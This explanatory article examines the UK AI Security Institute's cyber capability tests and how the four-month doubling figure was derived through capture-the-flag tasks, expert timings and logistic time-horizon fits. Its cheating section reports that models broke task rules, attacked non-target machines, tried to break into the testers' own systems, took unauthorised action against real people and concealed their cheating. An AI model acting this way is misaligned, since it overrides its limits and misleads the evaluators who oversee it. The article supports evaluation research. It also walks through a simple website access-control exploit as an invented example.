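# The UK government tests behind the claim that AI cyber capabilities double every four months

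## What ministers claimed and who ran the tests

The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can write and run computer code, and the same skill lets them attack computer systems. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, has tracked this ability since 2023. It focuses on frontier models, the most capable models available at a given date. In April 2026, two ministers cited one of its findings in an open letter to British business leaders.

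Liz Kendall, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, and Dan Jarvis, the Security Minister, wrote in their letter of 15 April 2026 that the most serious cyber attacks used to depend on a small number of expert criminals. They said new AI models were becoming able to do the experts' work of finding vulnerabilities (weaknesses in a system) and writing exploits (code or techniques that use those weaknesses). A week earlier, the AI company Anthropic had announced such a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and AISI had found it substantially better at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. Kendall and Jarvis wrote in *AI cyber threats* (2026) that, by AISI's assessment, "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months, compared to every 8 months previously".

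Kendall and Jarvis did not say which measure of capability was doubling. AISI had measured the length of the hacking tasks that models complete, where length means the time a human expert would need. Without that detail, readers could take the claim to be about something more alarming, such as the number of software flaws a model finds in a month. The sentence also omits the word "cyber", though most readers will have carried it over from the sentence before.

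The ministers also did not say how reliably a model had to complete tasks. A model that finishes an hour-long task half the time is a weaker tool than one that finishes it 80% of the time, and a growth rate measured at the first standard may not hold for the second. Nor did they give a starting date, so "previously" could mean either that progress used to be slower or that AISI used to estimate it as slower. These details matter because the two rates differ greatly. A quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, while one that doubles every eight months grows slightly less than threefold.

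### The institute behind the figure

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Peter Kyle, who then held Kendall's post, announced the present name in February 2025. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a House of Commons committee that "Security" better reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and fraud.

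When the ministers wrote to businesses, the AI Security Institute (AISI) was part of Kendall's own department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has a much smaller budget of about $10 million this year, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Several of AISI's senior people came from the companies whose models it tests, and others came from the security services. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, once led the governance team at OpenAI, and Adam Beaumont, the interim director, was chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ.

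In July 2026 the government broke up Kendall's department, and responsibility for AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). In October ministers promised AISI a further £120 million, The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

Government staff at AISI ran the models, scored them and calculated the growth rate. Newspapers attributed the doubling figure to "government-backed tests", as in the summary of Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks* (2026), which could suggest that the government had only sponsored or endorsed somebody else's tests. The phrase may come from the government, which called AISI "state-backed" and "government-backed" in a December 2025 press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.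 A government factsheet from the same day, *AI Security Institute* (2025), uses the more accurate "government-led testing".

Kendall and Jarvis also told businesses that AISI gives the government an "independently verified" assessment of what AI can do. This is fair if it means that AISI is independent of the AI companies, which have an interest in how their products score. It would be a stretch to take it to mean that outsiders have checked AISI's own numbers. Outsiders cannot easily rerun the tests, because AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse and, according to The Indian Express, shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

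### How AISI gets the models

AISI has no regulatory power, so it relies on voluntary agreements with developers for access to their models, often before public release. Beaumont (2025) reports in *Our 2025 year in review* that AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models by the end of that year. The review also lists a research partnership with Google DeepMind, and closer work with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere under those companies' wider agreements with the government.

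In return for access to their models, AISI tells the companies about any ways its testers find around the safeguards, so that the companies can fix the weaknesses. In one recent case, the testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI's researchers can test the leading models but do not learn how the companies trained them.

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, so few others could have produced an assessment for ministers to cite.

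Voluntary access can also lapse, which matters especially for a growth rate, because calculating one requires results from the best models of each period. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a letter from that month in which AISI acknowledged that no organisation outside the United States had access to a later Anthropic model, Mythos 5.1. In October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that, when asked how secure the arrangement was, Narayan conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about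 the permanence of any outcome".

### The basic terms

AISI tests models as agents, which means the model carries out a task of many steps by itself. It runs a command, reads the output and decides what to try next. The software that gives the model tools and a place to run commands is called a scaffold. Models read and write text in tokens, which are fragments of words, and testers can limit an attempt by capping the number of tokens the agent may use. In the tests behind the doubling figure, AISI capped each task at 2.5 million tokens.

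Much of the testing uses capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), a format from hacking competitions. The agent faces a self-contained target system with a weakness, and passes if it retrieves a hidden piece of text, the "flag". A computer can mark the result by checking for the flag. AISI sorts the tasks by difficulty, from those a technically minded non-expert could manage to expert tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience.

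A cyber range is a larger exercise that simulates a whole computer network. The agent has to chain many steps into one attack and move from machine to machine. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours.

AISI based the doubling figure on its narrow cyber suite, a collection of self-contained hacking tasks, because it had only two ranges in the spring of 2026, too few to draw a trend from. It uses a model's successes and failures on the suite to work out a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model completes with a stated probability. A time horizon of one hour describes how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model takes. The doubling time is the number of months it takes for the best models' time horizon to double, according to a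 curve that AISI fits to its results.

The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimates that the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the test suite. The same conditions apply to the doubling time, but the ministers did not mention any of them in their letter.

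### From the first estimate to the published method

The AI Security Institute (AISI) arrived at the eight-month figure in November 2025 and published it on 18 December in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In the report, the figure is the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that models complete with a 50% chance of success. That length had risen from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. AISI took the length of each task from experts' estimates and borrowed its method from METR, a research non-profit that tracks the same quantity for software engineering. It labelled eight months an "estimated upper bound", so the real doubling time might already have been shorter.

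The UK government's press release of the same day still specified "some cyber tasks" but left out the upper bound and the 50% given in the technical document. It did add a warning that the findings were neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world risk.

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) recalculated the doubling time as 4.7 months, for the period since late 2024 and at 80% reliability, and kept the estimate internal. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and six days later AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It reports that the model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, and was the first to finish The Last Ones. The evaluation gives no doubling rate or time horizon.

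The letter came two days after the evaluation. Kendall and Jarvis placed the claim about capabilities doubling every four months directly after a sentence about tests of advanced models, "including the AISI's evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos", so a business leader could reasonably have concluded that the rate came from that evaluation. The evaluation reported strong results for a single model, which cannot by themselves give a rate of growth. The December report supported the earlier figure of eight months, but no published method supported the new figure of four.

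AISI published its method on 13 May, four weeks after the letter. Its post describes the task suite, the 80% threshold, the token cap and how AISI fits the curve. For AISI's own tasks, it gives a doubling time of 4.7 months, not four. The post also covers a newer version of Mythos, and at least one early news report, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), opened with that instead of the growth rate.

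The delay does not make the ministers' number wrong, and the February estimate is close to it. But the AI Security Institute (AISI) also published its cautions four weeks late, after Kendall and Jarvis had told businesses that "the trajectory is clear". In its May post, AISI called its curve "an imperfect model" and wrote that it was neither a prediction nor a fixed law. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were both well above the earlier trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of faster growth.

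AISI's later results have favoured the faster reading. On 1 December 2026 it announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cyber range. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a rapid advance in cyber capability since April. AISI saw "no evidence" that the acceleration would slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

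## Choosing the hacking tasks, timing experts and scoring the models

To calculate a doubling time, AISI needs a set of hacking tasks, the time each task takes a human expert, and how often each model completes it. An error in any of these can affect the growth rate that ministers quoted.

The tasks make up the narrow cyber suite of the AI Security Institute (AISI). In its May post on the doubling time, AISI names two of the skills involved: reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its original code) and web exploitation (attacking websites and the services behind them). AISI adds that the suite covers only some of the capabilities that matter in real attacks.

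By the end of April 2026 the suite had 95 tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI built the advanced ones with two security companies, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular. Some require the agent to attack encryption or exploit errors in how a program handles memory, and others require it to unpack malware whose code is deliberately scrambled. AISI does not always use the same number of tasks. Its paper *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from 71.

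AISI chose the capture-the-flag format partly because the tasks are quick to mark, and developers often give it only a short time with a model before release. Ghanem (2025), who worked on AISI's cyber tests, explained this in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* and said that the institute first commissioned its own tasks and later adapted public ones from hacking competitions. Public tasks come with a record of how quickly human players solved them. But players also post their solutions online, so a model may have seen the answer in its training data and score well without the skill. Commissioned tasks largely avoid this problem, and AISI can fit them to the threats it worries about, but it has to find and time its own experts.

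AISI sorts tasks into four levels of difficulty: technical non-expert, apprentice (less than a year of experience), practitioner and expert. These levels can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because nobody can say how many times harder an expert task is than an apprentice task. AISI therefore also gives each task a length in human time, since a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task. Harder tasks don't always take longer, because a specialist may spot an obscure flaw in twenty minutes, while a simple but tedious search can take all day.

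### One task from set-up to flag

AISI does not publish its high-risk tasks, but an invented and very easy one shows how the format works.

A tester creates two small simulated computers on a private network. One runs the website of a fictional library, where members log in to see which books they have on loan. The agent controls the other through a command line. The tester puts the flag, say "overdue-heron-4471", in the librarian's loan record. The tester also builds a flaw into the website, which checks that visitors have logged in but not that the record they request is their own.

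AISI has released a public toolkit, *Inspect Cyber*, for building tasks like these. A tester writes one configuration file for the task and another for the computers it needs, and can then make variants with different instructions or tools. The toolkit also encourages testers to verify that the task can be solved, because even a very capable model would score zero on a broken task.

The agent receives the website's address, a guest login and an instruction to find the flag. It logs in, opens the guest's loan record and sees that the page address ends in 27. It changes the 27 to 26, and the website shows another member's loans, which reveals the mistake. The agent then writes a few lines of code to open records 1 to 25, finds the phrase in record 3 and submits it. A marking program compares the submission with the stored phrase and records a pass.

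Harder tasks have more obstacles between the login and the flag, or replace the website with a program whose code the agent cannot read. An agent that stops one step short of the flag still scores zero, the same as one that never gets past the login page. Ghanem counted this as a drawback because it makes partial progress hard to measure, and said AISI also studies the logs of failed attempts to see how far the agent got. Those logs don't affect the time horizon, which uses only success rates.

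### How AISI gives each task a human time

The AI Security Institute (AISI) would time an expert on the library task by giving them the same website and goal. AISI reports that it has timed experts on over a third of its tasks, which is at least 32 if the suite already had its 95 tasks. For the rest, it relies on experts' estimates of how long the work would take.

This improved on the December 2025 report, in which AISI used only estimates. As a result, the eight-month figure and the later 4.7-month figure may be based on different lengths for the same tasks. AISI does not say in its May post how much the timings differed from the earlier estimates.

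AISI acknowledges that other experts could be faster or slower than the ones it timed. Someone who has never used the target's software will need longer than someone who works with it every week. If AISI happened to time the newcomer, a model that solved the task would get credit for a longer task, and its time horizon would come out too long. Experts who give up create the opposite problem. Averaging only the times of those who finished leaves out people who were too slow or got stuck, so the task and the time horizon both look shorter than they are. AISI does not say how many experts attempted each task or how it handled unfinished attempts.

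AISI says only that its estimates could be too high or too low. An expert who already knows the solution may forget to allow for the hours a newcomer would lose on wrong turns, while a cautious expert may allow for obstacles that never appear.

If the human times are all wrong by the same factor, the doubling time does not change, but it can change if the error differs between short and long tasks. Suppose the best model's time horizon rises from 15 minutes to two hours in a year. That is three doublings, so the doubling time is four months. If every task really takes half as long as AISI thinks, the horizon rises from seven and a half minutes to one hour, which is still three doublings. But if only the long tasks take half as long, the horizon rises from 15 minutes to one hour, which is two doublings, and the doubling time becomes six months. If the long tasks instead take twice as long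 as AISI thinks, the horizon rises from 15 minutes to four hours, and the doubling time becomes three months.

The long tasks are also the ones AISI has the least evidence about. Only six tasks last eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and AISI has only a few human timings for these six. Having three experts attempt each of them would take at least 144 hours of specialist work. The choice of tasks also matters, because each one is a sixth of the group. AISI notes that a larger sample might contain long tasks that are easier or harder for models than the present six.

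AISI still prefers human times to other measures of difficulty because it considers them more objective. They are at least easy to interpret. But AISI acknowledges that models struggle with some tasks that take people little time, and easily complete others that people find difficult.

### How AISI scores a run

To estimate the doubling time, AISI runs every model in a simple scaffold. Two tests in Inspect Evals, a public collection that AISI helped to start, show what such a scaffold can contain. The collection's *Cybench* test gives the model a copy of Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security tools, and lets it install more software. In its *GDM Dangerous Capabilities* test, a set of tasks from Google DeepMind, the scaffold encourages the model to continue if it gives up.

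A better scaffold can raise the score of an unchanged model. For its December report, the AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks improving one leading model's scaffold, including its instructions and command-line tool. The success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. To reach 25% success, the best scaffold needed about 13% as many tokens as the original. Tests with a simple scaffold therefore underestimate what a determined attacker could get out of a model. AISI accepts this because using a common set-up lets it compare models over several years.

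Models can behave differently each time, so AISI gives each one several independent attempts at every task. It used ten attempts for older models, up to Claude 4 Opus, and has used five since GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. With five attempts, a model can score only 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% on a single task. AISI then averages these scores across tasks to get the chance that one attempt at a typical task succeeds.

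Other testers count successes differently. Google DeepMind gave its model ten attempts at each task and recorded a success if at least one worked, according to Inspect Evals. A model that solves a task on 10% of its attempts scores 10% by AISI's method but has a 65% chance of passing under Google DeepMind's rule, so percentages from the two methods aren't comparable. The 65% may matter more for an attacker who can retry without consequence, while AISI's average is more informative for one whose first failure would set off an alarm.

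### The scores from 2023 to 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that in late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of their attempts at apprentice-level tasks. By the December 2025 report, the best models averaged 50%. Models scored zero on expert-level tasks before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview scored 73%, although AISI allowed it many more tokens on these tasks than it had allowed earlier models on the easier ones.

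A newer model can have a higher success rate because it solves tasks that earlier models could not, or because it solves the same tasks more consistently. McFadyen and colleagues measured the two separately on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts, so one lucky success was not enough. They then measured how often the model solved those tasks. Newer models had more tasks within reach and solved them more consistently, and the gains were larger on the harder tasks. Consistency matters because AISI calculates its newer growth rate at 80% reliability, which occasional successes do not meet.

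The expert-level scores also show how poorly a task's length can predict whether a model will fail it. GPT-5.5 failed more than a quarter of its attempts at expert-level tasks. But it succeeded on every attempt at five of the six tasks that take a human expert over eight hours, with a far lower token limit. If those six were among the 95, most of GPT-5.5's failures must have been on shorter tasks.

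#### Why Mythos Preview has two scores

On 30 April 2026, in its evaluation of GPT-5.5, AISI scored Mythos Preview at 68.6% on expert-level tasks, down from the 73% it had published less than three weeks earlier. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* and The Decoder both reported the new figure without explaining the drop.

A change in the token limit is probably not the cause. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt when Mythos Preview scored 73%, and OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.5 gives the same limit for AISI's later tests.

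A change of model does not explain the difference either. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that Mythos Preview has two versions, an early one and a stronger one that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April. AISI tested the early version first. The report of 30 April still gave Mythos Preview's original result on the range The Last Ones, which was three complete attacks in ten attempts, whereas the stronger version later managed six. The 68.6% almost certainly belongs to the early version too.

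The four expert-level results in the April report may come from 21 tasks with five attempts each, since all four match a whole number of successes in 105 attempts.

| Model | Expert-level score | Successes this would imply, out of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 75 |
| Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | 51 |

On the same 105 attempts, 73% would be 77 successes. The difference would then be five attempts, the number a model makes at each task. AISI may have replaced a task, corrected the marking of one or run the model again. A new set of runs could easily differ this much by chance, since the statistical error on 105 attempts is between four and five percentage points. As far as the published coverage shows, AISI has not said which of these happened.

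Whatever the reason, the gap shows how much these scores can move when the model stays the same. It is larger than GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview of three attempts out of 105, which The Decoder describes as within the margin of error. The difference between either model and GPT-5.4 is at least 17 attempts, which is harder to put down to chance.

### What the tasks leave out

In capture-the-flag tasks like the library example, the agent knows that the system has a flaw and that a flag exists. A real attacker often knows neither, and may spend days on a system that turns out to be secure. The AI Security Institute also points out that even its expert-level tasks test skills in isolation, which is why it built its cyber ranges.

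In February 2025, Ghanem listed further gaps in capture-the-flag tests in general. Most of the targets run Linux, while company networks also contain Windows machines and specialised equipment. The simulated networks are tiny, and each machine can usually reach all the others, so the agent needs little exploration and meets few false leads. The agent also only has to find a piece of text, whereas a real thief would have to get the data out of the network and a saboteur would need to understand what the computers control.

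Ghanem most wanted the tests to include defenders. Organisations watch their networks for suspicious behaviour, and an agent that tries hundreds of passwords or opens every record on a website might trip an alarm within minutes. A typical capture-the-flag task doesn't penalise this behaviour. Ghanem also noted that competitions leave out the laborious parts of an attack, such as mapping a large network, because they are too dull, though an AI agent may save a human attacker the most time on those parts.

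The narrow suite also does not test whether models can trick an employee into handing over a password, which is how many attackers get into a network. AISI's cyber team had largely stopped studying such deception by early 2025. Ghanem said this was because the evidence for the risk was already good and the team's skills were more useful elsewhere.

In their letter, the ministers described AI both finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. AISI's tasks require some of each, but finding a flaw planted in a small target is a much narrower search than finding one in a large body of real software. Epoch AI collected about fifteen cyber tests, including AISI's, and concluded that they mostly measure how well a model can build exploits. It found no test that was still hard enough to separate the best models at finding vulnerabilities in source code.

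Most of these omissions make the tasks easier than real attacks, so success on the suite overstates how well a model would do alone against a defended company. But a real attacker can help the model, for example by suggesting a new approach when it gets stuck, as AISI's researchers do in some of their other tests. The scores behind the doubling time exclude such help, so they understate what a skilled person and a model could do together.

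### Cheating

The marking program in the library example checks only whether the agent submitted the right phrase, not whether it got the phrase by exploiting the website's mistake or by breaking the rules.

In July 2026 AISI reported that models often try to solve tasks in forbidden ways. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal by going outside a task's scope or breaking its explicit rules. AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations and in every model it checked, although it had not prompted the models to cheat. Some models searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked a machine that was not the target or probed the test software for the answer.

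The analysis covered 475 attempts by each of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). That number matches five attempts at each of 95 tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its attempts, or about 67 of the 475. AISI used another AI model to search the records for cheating and treats the resulting counts as minimums because this monitor may have missed some cases.

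In one evaluation, AISI set up a task incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Later in the year, AISI disclosed a more serious case, in which agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI has since tightened the security of its tests. If the changes also limit what an agent can reach or look up, scores from before and after may not be fully comparable.

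Cheating inflates a model's success rate only if it works and nobody notices. AISI says that its staff read the records of all its published capability evaluations to prevent this, and that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has affected the results. This is reassuring, but it depends on the reviewers recognising every cheat. They cannot rely on the models' own accounts, because the models' answers did not consistently disclose cheating when AISI asked about their behaviour, and their written reasoning often showed no sign of it.

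Other testers have seen cheats that worked. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, searched the records of its past evaluations and found that models had looked up published solutions to capture-the-flag tasks, and that some had crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended weakness. According to AISI, cheating also significantly affected an evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, the non-profit whose time-horizon method AISI borrowed.

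Even when a tester catches a cheat, the success rate depends on how the tester scores it. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task, solves it honestly six times, cheats twice and fails twice. Its success rate is 80% if the cheats count as successes, 60% if they count as failures and 75% if the tester discards them. Counting them as failures may be too harsh, since the model might have found an honest solution if there had been no shortcut. AISI does not say in its July post which rule it applies.

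Cheating would distort a growth rate most if newer models cheated more. AISI saw no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often, which is evidence against cheating being the reason scores rose. Results on long tasks are more vulnerable to cheating, though, because looking up the answer to a task that takes an expert ten hours may be as quick as looking up the answer to one that takes ten minutes. A model also makes only 30 attempts at the six longest tasks, five at each, so two undetected cheats would add almost seven percentage points to its success rate on them.

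## Turning success rates into a time horizon

AISI's tests produce a success rate for each model on each task and a human completion time for each task. To measure growth, AISI first has to reduce each model's results to a single length of time, called the time horizon.

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), using 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, that took people between one second and 30 hours. The method is adapted from item response theory, a set of statistical techniques used in designing exams. Exam designers work out how hard each question is from who gets it right. Kwa and colleagues instead based a task's difficulty on how long skilled people needed to complete it, which let them express a model's ability in minutes and hours.

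### Fitting the curve

A chart of one model's results can have a point for each task. The point's height shows the share of attempts that succeeded, and its horizontal position shows how long the task takes a human. The horizontal scale is logarithmic, so every doubling takes up the same space, and 5 and 10 minutes are as far apart as 5 and 10 hours. The points will generally fall from left to right, but with scatter, because a model may fail a ten-minute task and solve a five-hour one.

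The next step is to fit a logistic curve, a smooth S-shape that here starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%. The curve has the formula

P(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ H₅₀ − log₂ t)))

where P(t) is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a human expert t minutes. H₅₀ is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H₅₀, the two logarithms cancel, exp(0) is 1, and the chance is one half. A computer tries different values of H₅₀ and β and keeps the pair that makes the observed successes and failures most likely.

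The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers. A model that succeeds 80% of the time has four successes for every failure, so its odds are 4. In the formula, the odds equal exp(β(log₂ H₅₀ − log₂ t)). Setting them to 4 and taking natural logarithms gives β(log₂ H₅₀ − log₂ H₈₀) = ln 4, which rearranges to

H₈₀ = H₅₀ × 2^(−ln 4 / β)

If a hypothetical model has H₅₀ = 64 minutes and β = ln 2 (about 0.69), its odds of success halve every time the task doubles in length. Since ln 4 is twice ln 2, the exponent is −2, so H₈₀ is a quarter of H₅₀, or 16 minutes.

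| Human time for the task | Successes to failures | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 16 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 32 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 64 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 128 minutes | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 256 minutes | 1 to 4 | 20% |

A second invented model with the same H₅₀ but twice the β would have an 80% horizon of 32 minutes, twice as long as the first model's. For the real models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% horizon.

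### What AISI has not published

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave no formula for its horizons in its December 2025 report. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, says that its 80% horizons come from a "penalised-logistic fit to token-censored success rates". "Token-censored" probably means that a success counts only if the agent found the flag before reaching the token limit. "Penalised" means that the fitting procedure marks down some curves, usually steep ones, regardless of how well they match the results.

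AISI does not say what it penalises or how strongly, whether each model gets its own slope, or whether it gives less weight to groups of similar tasks, as METR does. METR publishes its raw data, so outsiders can refit its curves, but AISI's posts include no such data.

The penalty could affect AISI's results, because METR found that its own penalty distorted its estimates. METR (2026) explains in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* that its fits penalised steep slopes until March 2026, which it came to regard as a mistake. The penalty made every curve a little too shallow. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons, with a larger effect on earlier models. If AISI's penalty works the same way, its 80% horizons are too short, especially for earlier models, which would make growth look slightly faster than it was.

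If every model has the same slope β, then H₈₀ is the same fraction of H₅₀ for all of them, so the two horizons must double at the same rate. In November 2025, AISI estimated that both horizons were doubling every eight months. That agreement is reassuring if AISI fitted each model's slope separately, but a common slope would have guaranteed it.

### What a 16-minute horizon means

The AI Security Institute estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes under the institute's usual token limit. This means the model is expected to succeed 80% of the time on tasks like those in the institute's suite that take an expert 16 minutes, however long the model itself takes. Models are usually much faster than people at the tasks they solve, according to *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026).

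Sonnet 4.5 should also solve many tasks that take an expert longer than 16 minutes, but less often. If its curve had the same slope as the one in the invented example, the model would solve half of the tasks that take an expert 64 minutes. AISI has not published the real slope, but 64 minutes is at least consistent with its December report, which put the best models' 50% horizon at over an hour by mid-2025.

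The 80% is an average over many tasks, so a model might solve four out of five 16-minute tasks every time and the fifth never, rather than solving each one 80% of the time. METR's results are closer to the first pattern. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI models, and found that in 83% of cases a model's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. They would have expected about 60% if each attempt had been an independent draw from the fitted curve. An attacker whose AI model fails against a target should therefore expect less from trying again than the 80% figure implies.

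Even an 80% success rate may be too low for some uses, since METR points out that some work is worth handing to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, while AISI's whole suite had 95 tasks.

The requirement that tasks be similar to those in the suite is also restrictive. METR found that horizons for visual computer use, where the model works from what is on a screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks. A 16-minute horizon for self-contained hacking exercises therefore cannot be applied to parts of an attack that the suite omits, such as persuading an employee to reveal a password.

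### How easy tasks affect the result

Because two numbers describe the whole curve, results on very easy tasks can change the horizon for hard ones. METR showed this by taking Claude Opus 4.6's real results and changing every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The changes only improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

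This happens because a steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on trivial tasks. When a model fails a few of them anyway, perhaps through carelessness, the fitted curve has to be shallower to allow for those failures, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. A model that improves only on very long tasks may also get a shallower curve, and therefore a lower 80% horizon, even though it has become no worse at anything.

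METR tried about ten other ways of fitting a curve to the Opus 4.6 results. The 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. Estimates for other models varied less, because Opus 4.6's horizon was the closest to the length of the longest tasks in METR's suite. AISI reports 80% horizons, which depended more on the choice of method in METR's analysis.

No theory of how AI models fail requires a logistic curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems. It calls the logistic curve a convenient form and compares it with a curve in which success decays exponentially as human time increases. In the simplest version of the exponential curve, a 50% horizon of 64 minutes always implies an 80% horizon of about 21 minutes, instead of the 16 in the example above. On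 the Project Euler problems, the two curves ranked the models in much the same order and gave similar horizons.

### How AISI estimates the uncertainty

A different set of tasks, or another run of the same ones, would have given a different horizon. The AI Security Institute uses a bootstrap to estimate how much the horizon would vary, which treats the existing results as a stand-in for all the results the institute might have obtained.

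A computer draws tasks at random from the suite until it has as many as the suite contains. It can draw the same task more than once, so some tasks repeat and others are left out. For each task drawn, it then randomly samples the model's real attempts, again allowing repeats. It fits a new curve to the resampled data and records the horizon. Statisticians call this procedure hierarchical because it resamples tasks and then attempts within each task. AISI does this 1,000 times for each model. On its chart, an inner band covers the middle 50% of the resulting horizons and an outer band covers the middle 95%.

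METR's bootstrap resamples families of related tasks before it resamples tasks, because a model that can solve one task in a family can often solve the others. AISI mentions resampling only tasks and runs. If its suite contains close variants of the same exercise, its bands will be too narrow, because the bootstrap counts each variant as separate evidence.

These bands can be very wide. Using about 170 tasks, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. But an unusually hard set of tasks lowers every model's horizon, so comparisons between models are somewhat more certain than the individual horizons. For the same reason, Kwa and colleagues were more confident in their growth rate than in any one model's horizon.

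The bootstrap also treats the human times as exact, although AISI relies on experts' estimates for most of them. When METR compared estimates of this kind with timed attempts, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Errors of that size tend to lower 80% horizons. METR tentatively guesses that correcting for them would raise its own 80% horizons by about 20%, though it could not rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase.

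### When models solve the longest tasks

Estimating the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80% requires tasks long enough for the model to fail. The six longest tasks in the AI Security Institute (AISI) suite take experts between eight and 12 hours, and AISI reports that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. These tasks are no longer long enough for AISI to tell where the model's success rate would begin to drop.

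Two invented curves show how unstable the horizon becomes. The first passes through 95% success at one hour and 90% at 12 hours, and if extended to longer tasks, it reaches 80% at about 180 hours. The second also passes through 95% at one hour but is at 93% at 12 hours, and it does not reach 80% until about 50,000 hours, or roughly 25 years of full-time work. The curves differ by three percentage points at 12 hours, which is less than the effect of one attempt on a model's success rate over its 30 attempts at the six longest tasks.

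This is why AISI's upper error bars for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are so large. All of GPT-5.5's failures on the six longest tasks came from a single task. That task is missing from about 37% of bootstrap resamples, and in those GPT-5.5 has no failures beyond eight hours either. The fit can then put the horizon almost anywhere above the length of the longest task. Resamples with unusually many failures lower the horizon by much less than these raise it, so the error bars extend mostly upwards.

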